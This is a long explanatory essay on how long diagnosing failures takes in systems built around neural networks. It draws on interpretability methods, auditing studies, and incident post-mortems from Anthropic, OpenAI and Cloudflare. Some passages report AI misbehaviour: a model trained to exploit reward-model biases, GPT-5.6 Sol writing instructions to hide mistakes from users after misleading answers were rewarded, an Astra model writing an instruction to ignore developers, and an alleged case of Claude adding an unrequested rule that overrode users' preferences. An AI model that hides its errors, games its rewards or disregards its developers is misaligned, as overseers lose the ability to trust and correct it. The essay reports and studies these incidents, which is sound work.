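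Often nobody sees all the records. *Decentralized Diagnosis of Event-Driven Systems for Safely Reacting to Failures* extends the requirement to several observers, each with a partial view. At least one of them must recognise the fault within a bounded delay and before the system violates its safety specification. For the wholesaler, a shop manager who sees empty shelves might meet this requirement, even if head office sees only sales.

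To prove that a fault is diagnosable, engineers need a model that connects each fault to the events it causes. According to Lafortune and colleagues, Sampath's group put significant effort into building such models. The models described what happens when a valve sticks open or shut, when a pump fails on or off, and when the controller fails. The group could build them because it knew what each part was for and how it might break. Engineers don't have this knowledge about the faults of a neural network. Before they could list "the weights for holidays have grown too large" as a fault and work out its effects, they would have to find out which weights those are, which is most of the explanation they are looking for.

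The theory still works if the whole network counts as one part of a larger system. The wholesaler can list a corrupt sales feed, a wrong ordering rule and a bad prediction as three possible faults, and check whether it can use its records to tell them apart in time. A fault can therefore be safely diagnosable as a network fault even when nobody can put a limit on the time needed to explain it.

### Tools and the time they take

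The quickest tool is a behavioural test, in which staff change the input and observe the output. If the prediction drops from 4,000 to 400 when they lower the forecast temperature by one degree, they have a useful lead within minutes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, describes such tests as fast, inexpensive and scalable. However, two networks can calculate identical outputs in radically different ways, so a test shows what a network does but not how. Other methods score how much each input influenced a prediction, but two such methods can give substantially different scores for the same prediction.

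In ablation, an engineer switches off a unit or group of units inside the network, runs the network again and sees what changes. A single run of a small network is almost instant, but a network with 1,000 units needs 1,000 runs to test each unit alone, 499,500 to test every pair and about 166 million to test every group of three. Other units may also compensate for the one switched off, so that an important unit appears to do nothing.

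Engineers can use a sparse autoencoder to separate the meanings mixed together in polysemantic units. It is a second network, trained to express the first network's internal values as a combination of features. There are many more features than internal values, but only a few are active at a time. For the toy network above, it would ideally produce one feature for holidays, one for hot weather and one for promotions. A person or a language model then labels each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. Engineers have to do much of this work in advance, because a large model can have millions of features. Barez and colleagues caution that many of the features may be illusory or have no causal role in the model's behavior.

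An attribution graph connects features into a chain of steps from the input to the answer. To build one, Lindsey and colleagues first trained a "replacement model", which imitates Claude 3.5 Haiku using 30 million features that are easier to interpret. For a given prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the others, removed the weak connections and grouped related features by hand. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph contained a route from Dallas through Texas to Austin and a direct route from Dallas to Austin. Because the graph describes the replacement model, they had to test it on the original. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the original model answered "Sacramento".

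Anthropic reports that this takes "a few hours of human effort" for prompts of only tens of words. According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained researcher may spot the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours, though checking it can take longer. These times exclude training the replacement model and building the software to explore the graphs. If the wholesaler retrained its network every week, it would probably have to update the replacement model as well.

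These times also come only from successful attempts. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of the mechanism. The worked case above assumed that an explanation always arrives eventually. If only a quarter of failures yield an explanation, a firm that insists on having one before acting can act in time in at most a quarter of cases, however long its recovery window.

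Engineers can also trace a failure to the training data. The most direct test is to remove one example, train the network again and see whether the failure disappears. If training takes an hour and there are a million examples, testing each in turn would take 114 years. Researchers therefore estimate each example's effect from the weights and the direction in which the example would shift them, or search the data for matching text. Barez and colleagues point out that these methods attribute the behaviour entirely to the data and ignore the calculation inside the network. This may be enough for repair, since someone who finds a corrupt sales record can delete it and retrain. But finding that record does not reveal whether the network has learned the same mistake from others.

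### What human investigators have achieved

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested whether people could find a hidden fault in a language model. They trained the model to exploit the biases of reward models, including some it had never been rewarded for satisfying. For example, it recommended chocolate for soup. Four teams who did not know how the model had been trained then looked for worrying behaviour and its cause. Three uncovered the hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth, which could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not find it.

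The experiment shows that people can sometimes trace a learned behaviour to its origin, and it suggests that access matters a good deal. It is weaker evidence about ordinary failures, because someone had put this objective into the model and so there was a definite answer to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which uses similar auditing games to evaluate tools, notes that results can vary greatly with how researchers trained the model, and that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with implanted behaviours also helps with natural ones. However, the wholesaler's staff would have an advantage over the four teams, because they already know the symptom.

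A case study of a naturally occurring failure had more modest results. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) investigated why a language model that operates websites tries to use buttons and search boxes that do not exist, in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* They gave the model a list of the actions available on the page at each step, but 32.6% of the 2,071 actions it chose were not on the list. For example, when asked to find a particular used car, it tried to type into a search field on a page that had none.

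The failure was much easier to predict than to explain. A simple classifier that read the model's internal values before the model wrote anything scored 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With that score, it would rank a randomly chosen invalid action as more suspicious than a randomly chosen valid one 80% of the time. Pushing the internal values in the direction the classifier had found corrected 85% of the invalid actions but made 7% of the valid ones invalid. If those rates held for all 2,071 actions, the number of invalid actions would fall from about 675 to about 200.

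The attempts to find the mechanism failed. Adjusting the parts of the network that seemed most involved corrected at most 8.9% of the invalid actions. Disturbing single parts to provoke the failure did make the model choose invalid actions, but these were strings of gibberish instead of plausible search boxes. Disturbing the list of actions showed that the list mattered, but not which of its properties did. In half of the valid steps, the model had used the same element earlier and could recover it from its record of past actions. Existing sparse autoencoders yielded no interpretable features for the failure.

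Comparing a success fairly with a failure was also hard. An engineer debugging a program can change one thing and keep the rest the same. Aghzal and colleagues tried this by removing the model's correct choice from the list of actions. The model then chose an invalid action in only 38% of cases, and after one step the two runs were on different pages with different histories, so they could no longer be compared.

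*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) proposes a standard for calling such work debugging. The investigator must identify a stable part that causes the failure, predict what changing it will do, and state beforehand what would count as success or failure. Many current explanations fall short. The direction that corrected 85% of invalid actions also falls short, because it lost much of its effect when the list presented the actions slightly differently.

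By 2026, people could often do something about a failure that they could not fully explain. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the shortage of people to interpret the results the field's most pressing challenge, and expects that only automation can overcome it for the largest models. In *AuditBench* (2026), an AI investigator did best with tools that used only the outputs of the model under test, so better tools for studying a model's internals do not guarantee faster audits. Barez and colleagues note that studying internal mechanisms takes researcher time and slows iteration, and recommend it as a complement to quicker tests. They add that most methods for tracing a mechanism explain a single word or word fragment of output. A failure that develops over a long series of actions is harder to isolate.

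### Large programs and replayable networks

People can easily overstate how much more readable a program is than a neural network. A large program can have millions of lines, and no single person has read them all. Its parts may interact in ways that no one planned, and some bugs take weeks to find. Some networks are also small enough to understand. Researchers have worked out how toy networks do certain kinds of arithmetic, and others are designing networks with fewer connections that are easier to follow.

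This objection is right that readability is a matter of degree. That does not make programs and networks equally hard to diagnose, because an engineer can use names, specifications and the record of changes to find a part of the program small enough to read. But the premise has to be about how much longer a network takes to diagnose than the program that would replace it. In the worked case, opacity decided the outcome only for windows longer than 14.5 hours, a lower limit that depended on the program taking 8 hours to explain. If the program were so tangled that explaining it took five days, the lower limit would rise to 126.5 hours. The three-day window for the yoghurt would then be below that limit, and a firm that waited for an explanation would lose the yoghurt with either kind of component.

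A different objection is that engineers can observe a network far more completely than almost any other complex system. The operators at Three Mile Island could not see whether the relief valve had closed, and they could not rerun the accident to find out. The wholesaler can copy its network, save the exact input and record every intermediate value. If it also keeps the random choices, software and hardware the same, it can usually replay the failure as often as it likes without risking any stock. Barez and colleagues make a similar comparison with the brain, whose internal states are much harder for researchers to observe and change.

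Replay makes localisation much faster. The staff can run last month's network on this week's sales data, and this week's network on last month's data. If the new network predicts 4,000 crates on both sets of data and the old network does so on neither, the fault lies in the new version. If both networks make the error only on the new data, the data are the more likely cause. Two such runs might take minutes, and the staff don't need to know what any weight means. For this part of diagnosis, a network may be easier to deal with than a chemical plant, and it is doubtful that learned components are slow to diagnose.

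These advantages depend on preparation and access. A firm that rents a model over the internet usually cannot see its internal values or keep a copy of the version that failed. If the model continues to learn after deployment, the weights that caused the failure may be overwritten before anyone examines them. Replaying a model that acts on live websites also requires a saved copy of those sites, because the pages may have changed since the failure.

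Even with a perfect recording, an engineer still has to work out which readings matter and what they mean. Replay makes it easy to test a hypothesis about the mechanism, but someone has to think of the hypothesis first. Lindsey and colleagues expect that coming up with it will often be the hardest step, particularly as models become more capable.

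## How long diagnosis took in published incidents

Companies that sell access to learned components have to deal with whatever fails, whereas researchers who time their own investigations can choose which prompts to study. A few of these companies have published dated accounts of failures, called post-mortems. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that lowered the quality of its Claude models in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three more in its programming assistant, from March and April 2026. OpenAI gives dates for the goblins, which originated in training. For contrast, Cloudflare (2025), which carries traffic for its customers' websites, reports on an outage that began with a faulty data file for a machine-learning module.

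The table also includes three faults known from press reports and one developer's account. "By" marks the latest possible date, usually because the company had fixed the fault or announced its cause by then. An empty cell means there is no published date.

| Failure | Fault introduced | Noticed | Localised | Mitigated | Explained | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 Aug 2025 | Aug 2025 | | 4 Sep 2025 | by 12 Sep 2025 | Routing code |
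| Claude: stray characters in answers | 25 Aug 2025 | | by 28 Aug 2025 (Opus 4.1) | 28 Aug to 2 Sep 2025 | by 12 Sep 2025 | Server configuration |
| Claude: likeliest word dropped | 25 or 26 Aug 2025 | | | 4 to 12 Sep 2025 | by 12 Sep 2025 | Compiler |
| Codex: start-up fault | 1 Oct 2025 | | by 8 Jan 2026 | 9 Jan 2026 | by 8 Jan 2026 | Program code |
| ChatGPT: goblins | by Nov 2025 | Nov 2025 | | mid-Mar 2026 | by 29 Apr 2026 | Reward signal in training |
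| Cloudflare: outage | 18 Nov 2025, 11:05 | 11:31 | 13:37 | 13:05 in part, 14:30 mostly | same day | Data file and the query behind it |
| Claude Code: less reasoning by default | 4 Mar 2026 | early Mar 2026 | | 7 Apr 2026 | | Product setting |
| Claude Code: reasoning deleted | 26 Mar 2026 | | | 10 Apr 2026 | by 10 Apr 2026 | Program code |
| Claude Code: limit on words | 16 Apr 2026 | | by 20 Apr 2026 | 20 Apr 2026 | | Written instructions to the model |
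| GPT-5.6 Sol: instructions to hide mistakes | by 30 May 2026 | 9 Jul 2026 | | | by 16 Sep 2026 | Rewards in training |
| Unreleased Astra model: instructions to ignore developers | 18 Jul 2026 | 9 Aug 2026 | | | | Unknown |

### Three overlapping faults in Claude

On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's routing software began sending about 0.8% of requests for one Claude model, Sonnet 4, to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could take much longer inputs. Those servers gave worse answers. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server, so a few users got repeated poor answers while most noticed nothing. On 29 August, a routine change in how the servers shared the load sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. Anthropic released a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the error began, but it did not reach every cloud platform until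 18 September.

The stray characters came from a 25 August misconfiguration of servers that use Google's TPU chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to a token (a word or part of a word) that made no sense in context. Some people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and others got code with obvious syntax errors.

The software developer Willison quotes a notice in which Anthropic said that an update to its serving software had made another model, Opus 4.1, give worse answers, and that it had rolled the update back. By his count, the problem had lasted 56.5 hours. The model and dates match those of the stray-character problem, but the misconfiguration stayed in place for Sonnet 4 until 2 September, five days after the rollback for Opus 4.1.

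The third fault was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a particular chip. Claude is too large for one chip, so finding the most likely tokens means comparing probabilities across many chips, and Anthropic used a fast approximate method for this. For certain model configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests, the method returned completely wrong results and could discard the most likely token. A workaround from December 2024 had accidentally hidden the defect until new code removed the workaround on 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates). The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next, and the symptoms changed depending on which unrelated operations ran before and after the faulty one and whether engineers had turned on debugging tools.

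Anthropic rolled back the new code for the model Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, and for Opus 3 on 12 September after noticing complaints that fitted the fault. On 9 September, Anthropic's public status log, *Model output quality* (2025), listed Sonnet 4 among the affected models. In its post-mortem on 17 September, however, Anthropic said only that the fault might have affected Sonnet 4, because engineers had been unable to reproduce it there. They rolled back the code for Sonnet 4 as a precaution.

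### Why nobody saw the faults sooner

Detecting the routing error took much of the 30 days it lasted. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual mix of praise and criticism, and it did not open an investigation until late August. Its standard tests of answer quality showed nothing wrong.

Some arithmetic shows how a test can miss such a fault. Suppose a healthy model passes 80% of test questions and a misrouted request has only a 40% chance of passing. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the average pass rate falls by 0.8% of 40 percentage points, or 0.32 points. An engineer who compares two test runs of n questions each, one from before the fault and one from after, has to allow for chance differences with a standard error of about

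√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ n)

Each run needs 125,000 questions for a drop of 0.32 points to be twice this standard error. If 16% of requests are misrouted, the drop is 6.4 points and 313 questions per run are enough. The pass rates are invented, but whatever they are, a fault that affects one-twentieth as many requests takes 400 times as many questions to find.

Even a large test misses a fault if none of its requests pass through the faulty part. After the incident, Anthropic decided to run its quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers, to catch routing errors of this kind. Tests can also miss faults because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a stray token breaks a line of code, the model may see the error when it runs the program and rewrite the line, and a test that scores only the finished program records a success.

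The faults overlapped, and each produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the complaints were contradictory. Engineers also couldn't reliably judge a repair by whether complaints stopped, because another fault could still be causing them. The rollback on 2 September removed the stray characters from Sonnet 4, but the routing error continued to affect Sonnet 4 users for two more days. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, which looked like ordinary maintenance. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read, so they often lacked the failed examples they needed to reproduce a fault.

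### Three product changes in Claude Code

Anthropic began investigating complaints about Claude Code, its programming assistant, in early March 2026 and eventually traced them to three changes in the product.

The longest-lasting problem came from a deliberate decision. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning that Claude did before answering in Claude Code, because long pauses made the program look frozen. It told users about the change in the program. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic responded with notices and a selector for turning the setting back up. Most users kept the lower default, and Anthropic restored the old one on 7 April. Anthropic can't have spent many of those 34 days searching for a mechanism, because its own tests had already shown slightly lower intelligence at the new setting. It took that long to decide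 that the trade-off was wrong.

Anthropic did have to search for the error that deleted Claude's reasoning. Claude normally keeps its reasoning in the conversation history so it can later see why it made a particular edit. From 26 March, the program was supposed to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour, to make the session resume faster. Because of a coding error, it kept clearing reasoning on every later turn. Claude continued to work with less and less of a record of what it was trying to do, and it seemed forgetful and repetitive to users. Some also complained that their usage allowance ran out too quickly. Anthropic believes the error caused this too, because each deletion forced the system to reprocess text that it would otherwise have kept ready for reuse.

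It took over a week to find and confirm this cause, and the fix came on 10 April, after 15 days. Human reviewers, automated reviews and several kinds of test had all passed the faulty code, though one of two Claude models later found the error when given the code. Two unrelated experiments also made diagnosis harder. One ran only on the company's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the error in most sessions, so staff could not reproduce it even with the version customers had.

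On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to Claude's standing instructions that limited it to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final answer. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions one by one and ran a broader set of tests. In one of these tests, the line lowered performance by 3%. They withdrew it on 20 April, four days after its release. Anthropic has not explained publicly why a word limit makes Claude write worse code, but engineers only needed to identify the line to remove it.

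People outside Anthropic could also measure the failure. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an audit by one user, Stella Laurenzo, of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 actions by Claude. She found that Claude had become more likely to edit without researching first. The symptoms she reported fit the three causes Anthropic identified, though the company has not confirmed all her claims. InfoQ also reports that another user found the word limits still in the instructions after Anthropic had announced their removal, so the date of that repair may be uncertain.

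### How a network hides faults in readable code

None of these six faults lay in Claude's weights. At least two, the routing error and the deleted reasoning, were ordinary mistakes in readable, human-written code. The network still contributed to the delay by turning definite errors into a vague decline in quality. When Claude Code lost its reasoning, it kept giving plausible answers that were somewhat worse on average, whereas an ordinary form that lost a customer's entries would show empty fields or stop working.

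The wholesaler could have the same problem. If its ordering program passed last year's prices to the network by mistake, the network would still return a believable number for every product. The staff would see poor predictions and suspect the network, although the fault would be in a line of code that anyone could read.

OpenAI had a mild version of this problem in July 2026. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, and staff wondered whether such games were unusually difficult for their models. OpenAI then found that two settings outside the model accounted for much of the low score. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other had it summarise its history when that grew too long. Turning both on tripled scores on the public tasks.

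These incidents weaken the earlier argument that staff can locate faults quickly. Two short runs can show whether the network or its data is at fault if staff have the failed input, a working copy of the old system and a failure that repeats. In 2025 Anthropic often lacked the input, and one fault did not repeat reliably. In 2026 staff had the right version of the program but still could not reproduce the error. Opacity can therefore make a fault slower to locate as well as to explain, so a rollback may come too late even if staff do not wait for an explanation.

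It is uncertain how much of the delay was due to the neural network. Faults that disappear when engineers turn on debugging tools, or that appear only in sessions left idle for an hour, would be hard to find in any large program. Anthropic also blames its own tests, which were too narrow, and the fact that many of its staff were not using the public version. A fair comparison would time the diagnosis of the same fault in a system with a neural network and in one with a readable component in its place, but nobody appears to have done this.

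An investigation may also end without finding a single cause. Users of Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, complained of a decline around the launch of a new model on 15 September 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how a group of engineers then worked on nothing else from Monday to Friday, proposing explanations and testing them one by one. OpenAI switched its own staff to the customers' set-up, removed over 60 optional settings to reduce the number of possible causes, and sorted through more than 100 complaints a day.

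The engineers found several small problems. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. Answers became less accurate when the program summarised a long conversation several times. A coding error made the model switch languages in mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. One version of the software also added two blank lines to each request, but further tests showed that this made no difference. Tibo concludes that a combination of small faults and changes in behaviour was responsible, and that there was no large fault.

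In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the developer johnzfitch says the search missed at least one fault. He traces it to a security measure that ran before the main program started and was first released on 1 October 2025. He reported the cause 99 days later, on 8 January 2026, with instructions for reproducing the fault, and says it was fixed the next day. This is his own account of the discovery. If it is right, the fault was easy to fix once the cause was known.

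### When training was at fault

ChatGPT's overuse of the word "goblin" is the best-documented case in which the fault lay in training. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and staff were checking its verbal habits when a researcher who had seen "goblin" in a few responses asked them to include the word. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming.

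A few months later, a larger increase with GPT-5.4 led to the second analysis, which pointed to the "Nerdy" personality. Staff then compared the rewards for answers with and without creature words on the same training tasks. The personality's reward signal favoured the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. To find out why mentions of goblins also appeared in ordinary conversations, they tracked how often the words appeared during training with and without the personality's instructions. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

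This explanation covers training, not the calculation inside the network. OpenAI can identify the reward that encouraged the habit and give good evidence of how it spread, but it can't identify which weights make the model mention goblins. The explanation was enough for the company to repair the problem by removing the reward signal and filtering examples with creature words out of the training data.

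GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone knew the cause, so the repair came too late for it, and its training data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. GPT-5.5 mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality. Staff noticed this as soon as they tested the model in Codex, and they added a written instruction to suppress the habit. Of all the published cases, this is the closest to the kind of failure the argument is about, one that spreads before people understand it. However, the harm was slight, and OpenAI could limit it without retraining.

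The explanation was published about five months after the habit was first noticed, but nobody was investigating for all of that time. The company looked once, decided the habit was minor, and returned to it when it grew. The five months reflect the company's priorities as much as the difficulty of diagnosis.

A more serious case followed within weeks. When their work becomes too long to take in at once, OpenAI's models summarise it and continue from the summary. During a training run that ended on 30 May 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol began to write instructions into these summaries to hide mistakes from the user. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol'un hatalarını gizlemek için talimatlar yazdığını açıkladı*, a Turkish news report by TRT Haber, states that a monitoring system caught this on 9 July. Detection took at least 40 days, although the instructions were in plain language and appeared in 2.15% of summaries. According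 to OpenAI, the model did this because misleading answers had earned higher rewards in training.

OpenAI had no explanation for another failure. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, a Romanian news report, an unreleased model from the company's Astra family wrote instructions unrelated to its task into 27 summaries, including one to ignore messages from developers. This happened on 18 July, and OpenAI discovered it 22 days later. Using the method that had worked for the goblins, OpenAI looked for a reward advantage that could have taught the model to do this, but found no obvious one.

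### A fault that stopped the program

Cloudflare's engineers traced the cause of an outage on 18 November 2025 within hours. The company uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a request to a website comes from a person or a bot. The model depends on a file that lists its features, the traits of a request it considers, and a database query rebuilds this file every five minutes. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database's permissions. The query then returned duplicate entries because it did not specify which part of the database to search. The duplicates increased the file from about 60 features to more than 200, the limit in the program that read it. The program stopped, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages.

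According to Cloudflare's timeline, the first errors reached customers at 11:28, which matches outside monitoring by ThousandEyes (2025). An automated test raised the alarm at 11:31, and people began to investigate a minute later. By 13:37 they were confident that the file was the trigger. They stopped its distribution at 14:24, and by 14:30 a good copy had restored most traffic. Detection took 3 minutes, localisation about two hours, and deciding on a fix and applying it just under an hour.

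Engineers might have located the fault sooner without two coincidences. Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so each rebuild could produce either a good file or a bad one, and the whole network recovered and failed again. This is unusual for an internal error, and engineers suspected an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on separate equipment, then went down for an unrelated reason, and to some of the team this looked like confirmation of an attack. They interpreted new evidence to fit their tentative explanation, much as operators do in Perrow's account.

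The permissions change affected two versions of Cloudflare's traffic software differently, which makes the contrast with Claude clearer. Cloudflare was moving customers from the old version to the new one, and the bad file crashed only the new one. The old version kept running with the same file but gave every request a bot score of zero. That score was valid but wrong for real visitors, so customers who blocked bots turned away large numbers of them. The alarm at 11:31 responded to errors, so it might not have sounded if every customer had been on the old version.

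The designers had limited the file's size to save memory, but the limit also unintentionally shortened the diagnosis, because exceeding it caused an immediate and obvious loss of traffic. A check that rejected the oversized file and kept the previous one would have raised the alarm as quickly without stopping traffic. Cloudflare has since begun to inspect its own configuration files as strictly as it inspects files from users.

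Opacity may not account for the whole difference between hours and weeks of diagnosis. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019, so it had good reason to put all available staff on it. The model's weights also played no part in the crash, because it happened before the model could make a prediction from the bad file.

### What the dates can support

Two of the figures come close to measuring diagnosis alone. Cloudflare took two hours to diagnose its fault, and Anthropic took a week or more to find out why Claude Code was losing its reasoning. A week is too long for the wholesaler's yoghurt, which has a three-day window, and far too long for the fish. Two hours would be short enough for both products. But the faults at both companies were in readable code or data, so neither figure measures how long it takes to explain a fault in the weights. The other intervals in the table mix diagnosis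 with slow detection, low priority or time spent deciding.

Several of these diagnoses probably took longer because little was at stake. Nobody urgently needed to explain the goblins, and a firm about to lose its stock would work faster than OpenAI did. But it would have fewer ways to find the cause. Anthropic and OpenAI employ the people who built their models and can inspect everything from the training data to the chips, while a wholesaler that rents a model may not even learn that its supplier has changed it.

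Companies also choose which failures to describe. Anthropic says it does not usually publish this much technical detail and made an exception because of the scope and complexity of the faults. Faults that engineers fix in an afternoon rarely get such a report, so the published cases may make diagnosis look slower than it usually is. Faults that nobody has noticed or understood are also missing, which makes diagnosis look faster. There is no way to tell which effect is larger.

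OpenAI's new disclosure rules may make its record of incidents less selective. The GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra cases come from six reports released on 16 September 2026 with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, the company's procedure for disclosing unintended model behaviour. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* gives the deadlines as six business days for cases that are ready to publish, twelve for those that need a minor investigation, and longer for complex ones. Mediafax adds that OpenAI may publish before it has established the cause. Such reports would give better detection dates and show how often an explanation is still missing. OpenAI warns that the first six are individual cases and do not indicate how common such behaviour is.

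A dispute from late 2026 shows that the stages of diagnosis can be completed at very different times. The head of Keeper, a matchmaking company, claims that on 20 October Claude added a rule to its software that made it disregard members' stated preferences about skin tone. Mint's *Anthropic reacts as Claude accused of altering AI matchmaking startup's code* reports that the company found the rule in a later audit using a rival model, Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The fault was then easy to locate because the change history listed Claude as co-author of the code. Keeper's head alleges sabotage, whereas an Anthropic employee attributes such reports to overcaution and says that Claude can adhere too strictly to rules it has set itself during long tasks. Independent researchers have not yet verified the claims, and Keeper began restoring the preferences without waiting for agreement on the cause.

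## Whether AI systems can speed up diagnosis

Most of the evidence that learned components take long to diagnose comes from diagnoses made by people. An AI system that could do the same work in minutes would weaken the first premise, even if networks remained as hard to interpret as they are now. It could look for faults in the software, data and settings around a model, where most of the published faults were, and for the cause of the model's own behaviour when everything around it works.

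### Faults in the software around a model

In April 2026, Anthropic had two of its models review the code change that had caused Claude's reasoning to be deleted. Its engineers had needed over a week to find the error. Opus 4.7 found it when it also had the other code it needed for context, but its predecessor, Opus 4.6, did not. According to Anthropic, the error lay where three parts of its software met, so a reviewer who saw only one of them could easily miss it.

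The models had an easier task than the engineers, who first had to reproduce the symptom and find the change responsible. Anthropic doesn't report how long the review took or how often the models flagged harmless changes. A single error is also weak evidence of how often either model would succeed. If such reviews prove reliable, they may help most by catching errors before release, when there is no failure to diagnose yet.

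Benchmarks for cloud software test whether a model can find the cause of a failure. Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) contains 335 failures from three business systems, with over 68 GB of telemetry (the logs, measurements and request traces that software records as it runs). According to Gopal and Krishnan's *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026), a model receives about 2 GB of records covering the half-hour in which the failure happened. It has to name the faulty component, the reason for the failure, when it began to within 60 seconds, or some combination of these. An answer counts as correct only if every requested item is right. The best score in January 2025 was 11.34%.

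Scores have risen a good deal since 2025. In *From General Agents to RCA Experts*, Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the most recent fifth of the cases from each system. GPT-5.5, working in OpenAI's Codex without special preparation, averaged 44.9%. Its average rose to 58% with OpsHarness, a program that collects lessons from past diagnoses of a system and supplies them for the next one. The comparison with 2025 is rough because the older score covers all the cases.

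The models are also fast. A diagnosis with OpsHarness took 325 seconds on average, whereas an on-call engineer can take tens of minutes to locate a fault. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) ran six openly available models on similar tasks. Its 48,000 runs took 228 days of computing in total, or about seven minutes each.

Many of the wrong answers come from a lack of knowledge about the particular system. In one of Huang and colleagues' cases, a telecom service slowed down. The model found the right period but picked a network-error counter as the cause because its value had jumped the most. That counter was always erratic under load, and the actual cause was an overloaded processor elsewhere, whose reading had changed less in absolute terms but was normally close to zero. An engineer who had worked on the system for a year would probably have known to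 ignore the counter.

To measure how much such knowledge helps, Gopal and Krishnan extracted rules from failures in one installation of an online market system and gave them to GPT-5.2 for diagnosing failures in another. The share of fully correct answers rose from 14.1% to 35.9%. Rules that the model wrote from the list of fault types and measurements alone raised it only to 19.2%. The useful rules therefore depended on past failures that somebody had already diagnosed, and a firm has no such record when it first faces a given kind of failure. Huang and colleagues likewise found that most of OpsHarness's mistakes occurred on kinds of fault it had not met before. It diagnosed a database fault in under two minutes when the fault recurred a day after an engineer had confirmed its cause.

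Longer investigation by an AI model does not reliably improve its diagnosis. *ITBench-AA* (2026), a benchmark from Artificial Analysis and IBM, contains 59 incidents in Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many computers. A model scores zero on an incident if it misses any root cause, and loses points for naming things that were not causes. At the launch in May, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%. GPT-5.5 took an average of 31 steps per incident and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 83 steps and scored 30%. Models that kept searching tended to add symptoms to their list of causes. On a later Artificial Analysis leaderboard, GPT-5.6 Sol is first with 56.2%.

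Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) warn in *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners* that an average score may also be a poor guide for a particular firm. In Huang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 without OpsHarness was right in 23% of cases on one system and 67% on another.

A correct diagnosis may not explain the failure. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), another benchmark for cloud failures, records which evidence a model gathers before it answers. It reports that GPT-5 gave the right diagnosis on incomplete evidence in 33.1% of the cases on one system. The model often stopped at log messages that usually accompany a certain fault and never inspected the faulty part. *DataTrace* (2026) cites a similar result for programming, where 0.5% to 23.2% of the runs that produced a working repair, depending on the model, reached it by a chaotic or unchecked route. A lucky guess can be enough to switch to a spare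 part, but an engineer repairing the original needs to know what is wrong with it.

These benchmarks cover only part of the response. OpenRCA specifies which half-hour to search, so it does not test detection, which took up much of the 30 days that Anthropic's routing error lasted. Choosing and carrying out a corrective action also take time. Even with the right troubleshooting guide attached, serious incidents at Microsoft took an average of about 13 hours to mitigate, down from about 18, according to figures cited by Huang and colleagues.

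Most of the benchmark faults, such as an overloaded processor, a full disk or a broken network connection, also leave clear records, unlike a bad forecast. An AI system could still check the sales feed, the ordering program and the latest release within minutes, and perhaps run the old and new networks on each other's data. This would speed up localisation for the wholesaler, but the benchmarks do not measure how well it would work.

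### Causes of a model's own behaviour

In July 2025, Anthropic presented three agents (AI systems that carry out a series of steps on their own) for finding unwanted behaviour in language models. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an investigator agent that can talk to a model, analyse its training data and inspect its internal features. In one example, the features suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by testing the model in conversation.

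Anthropic also asked the investigator to find the hidden objective of a specially trained model, a challenge that human teams had faced earlier. VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* reports that the investigator found the root cause in 10% to 13% of attempts, and in 42% when the researchers combined the findings of many runs. Another of the three agents held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models.

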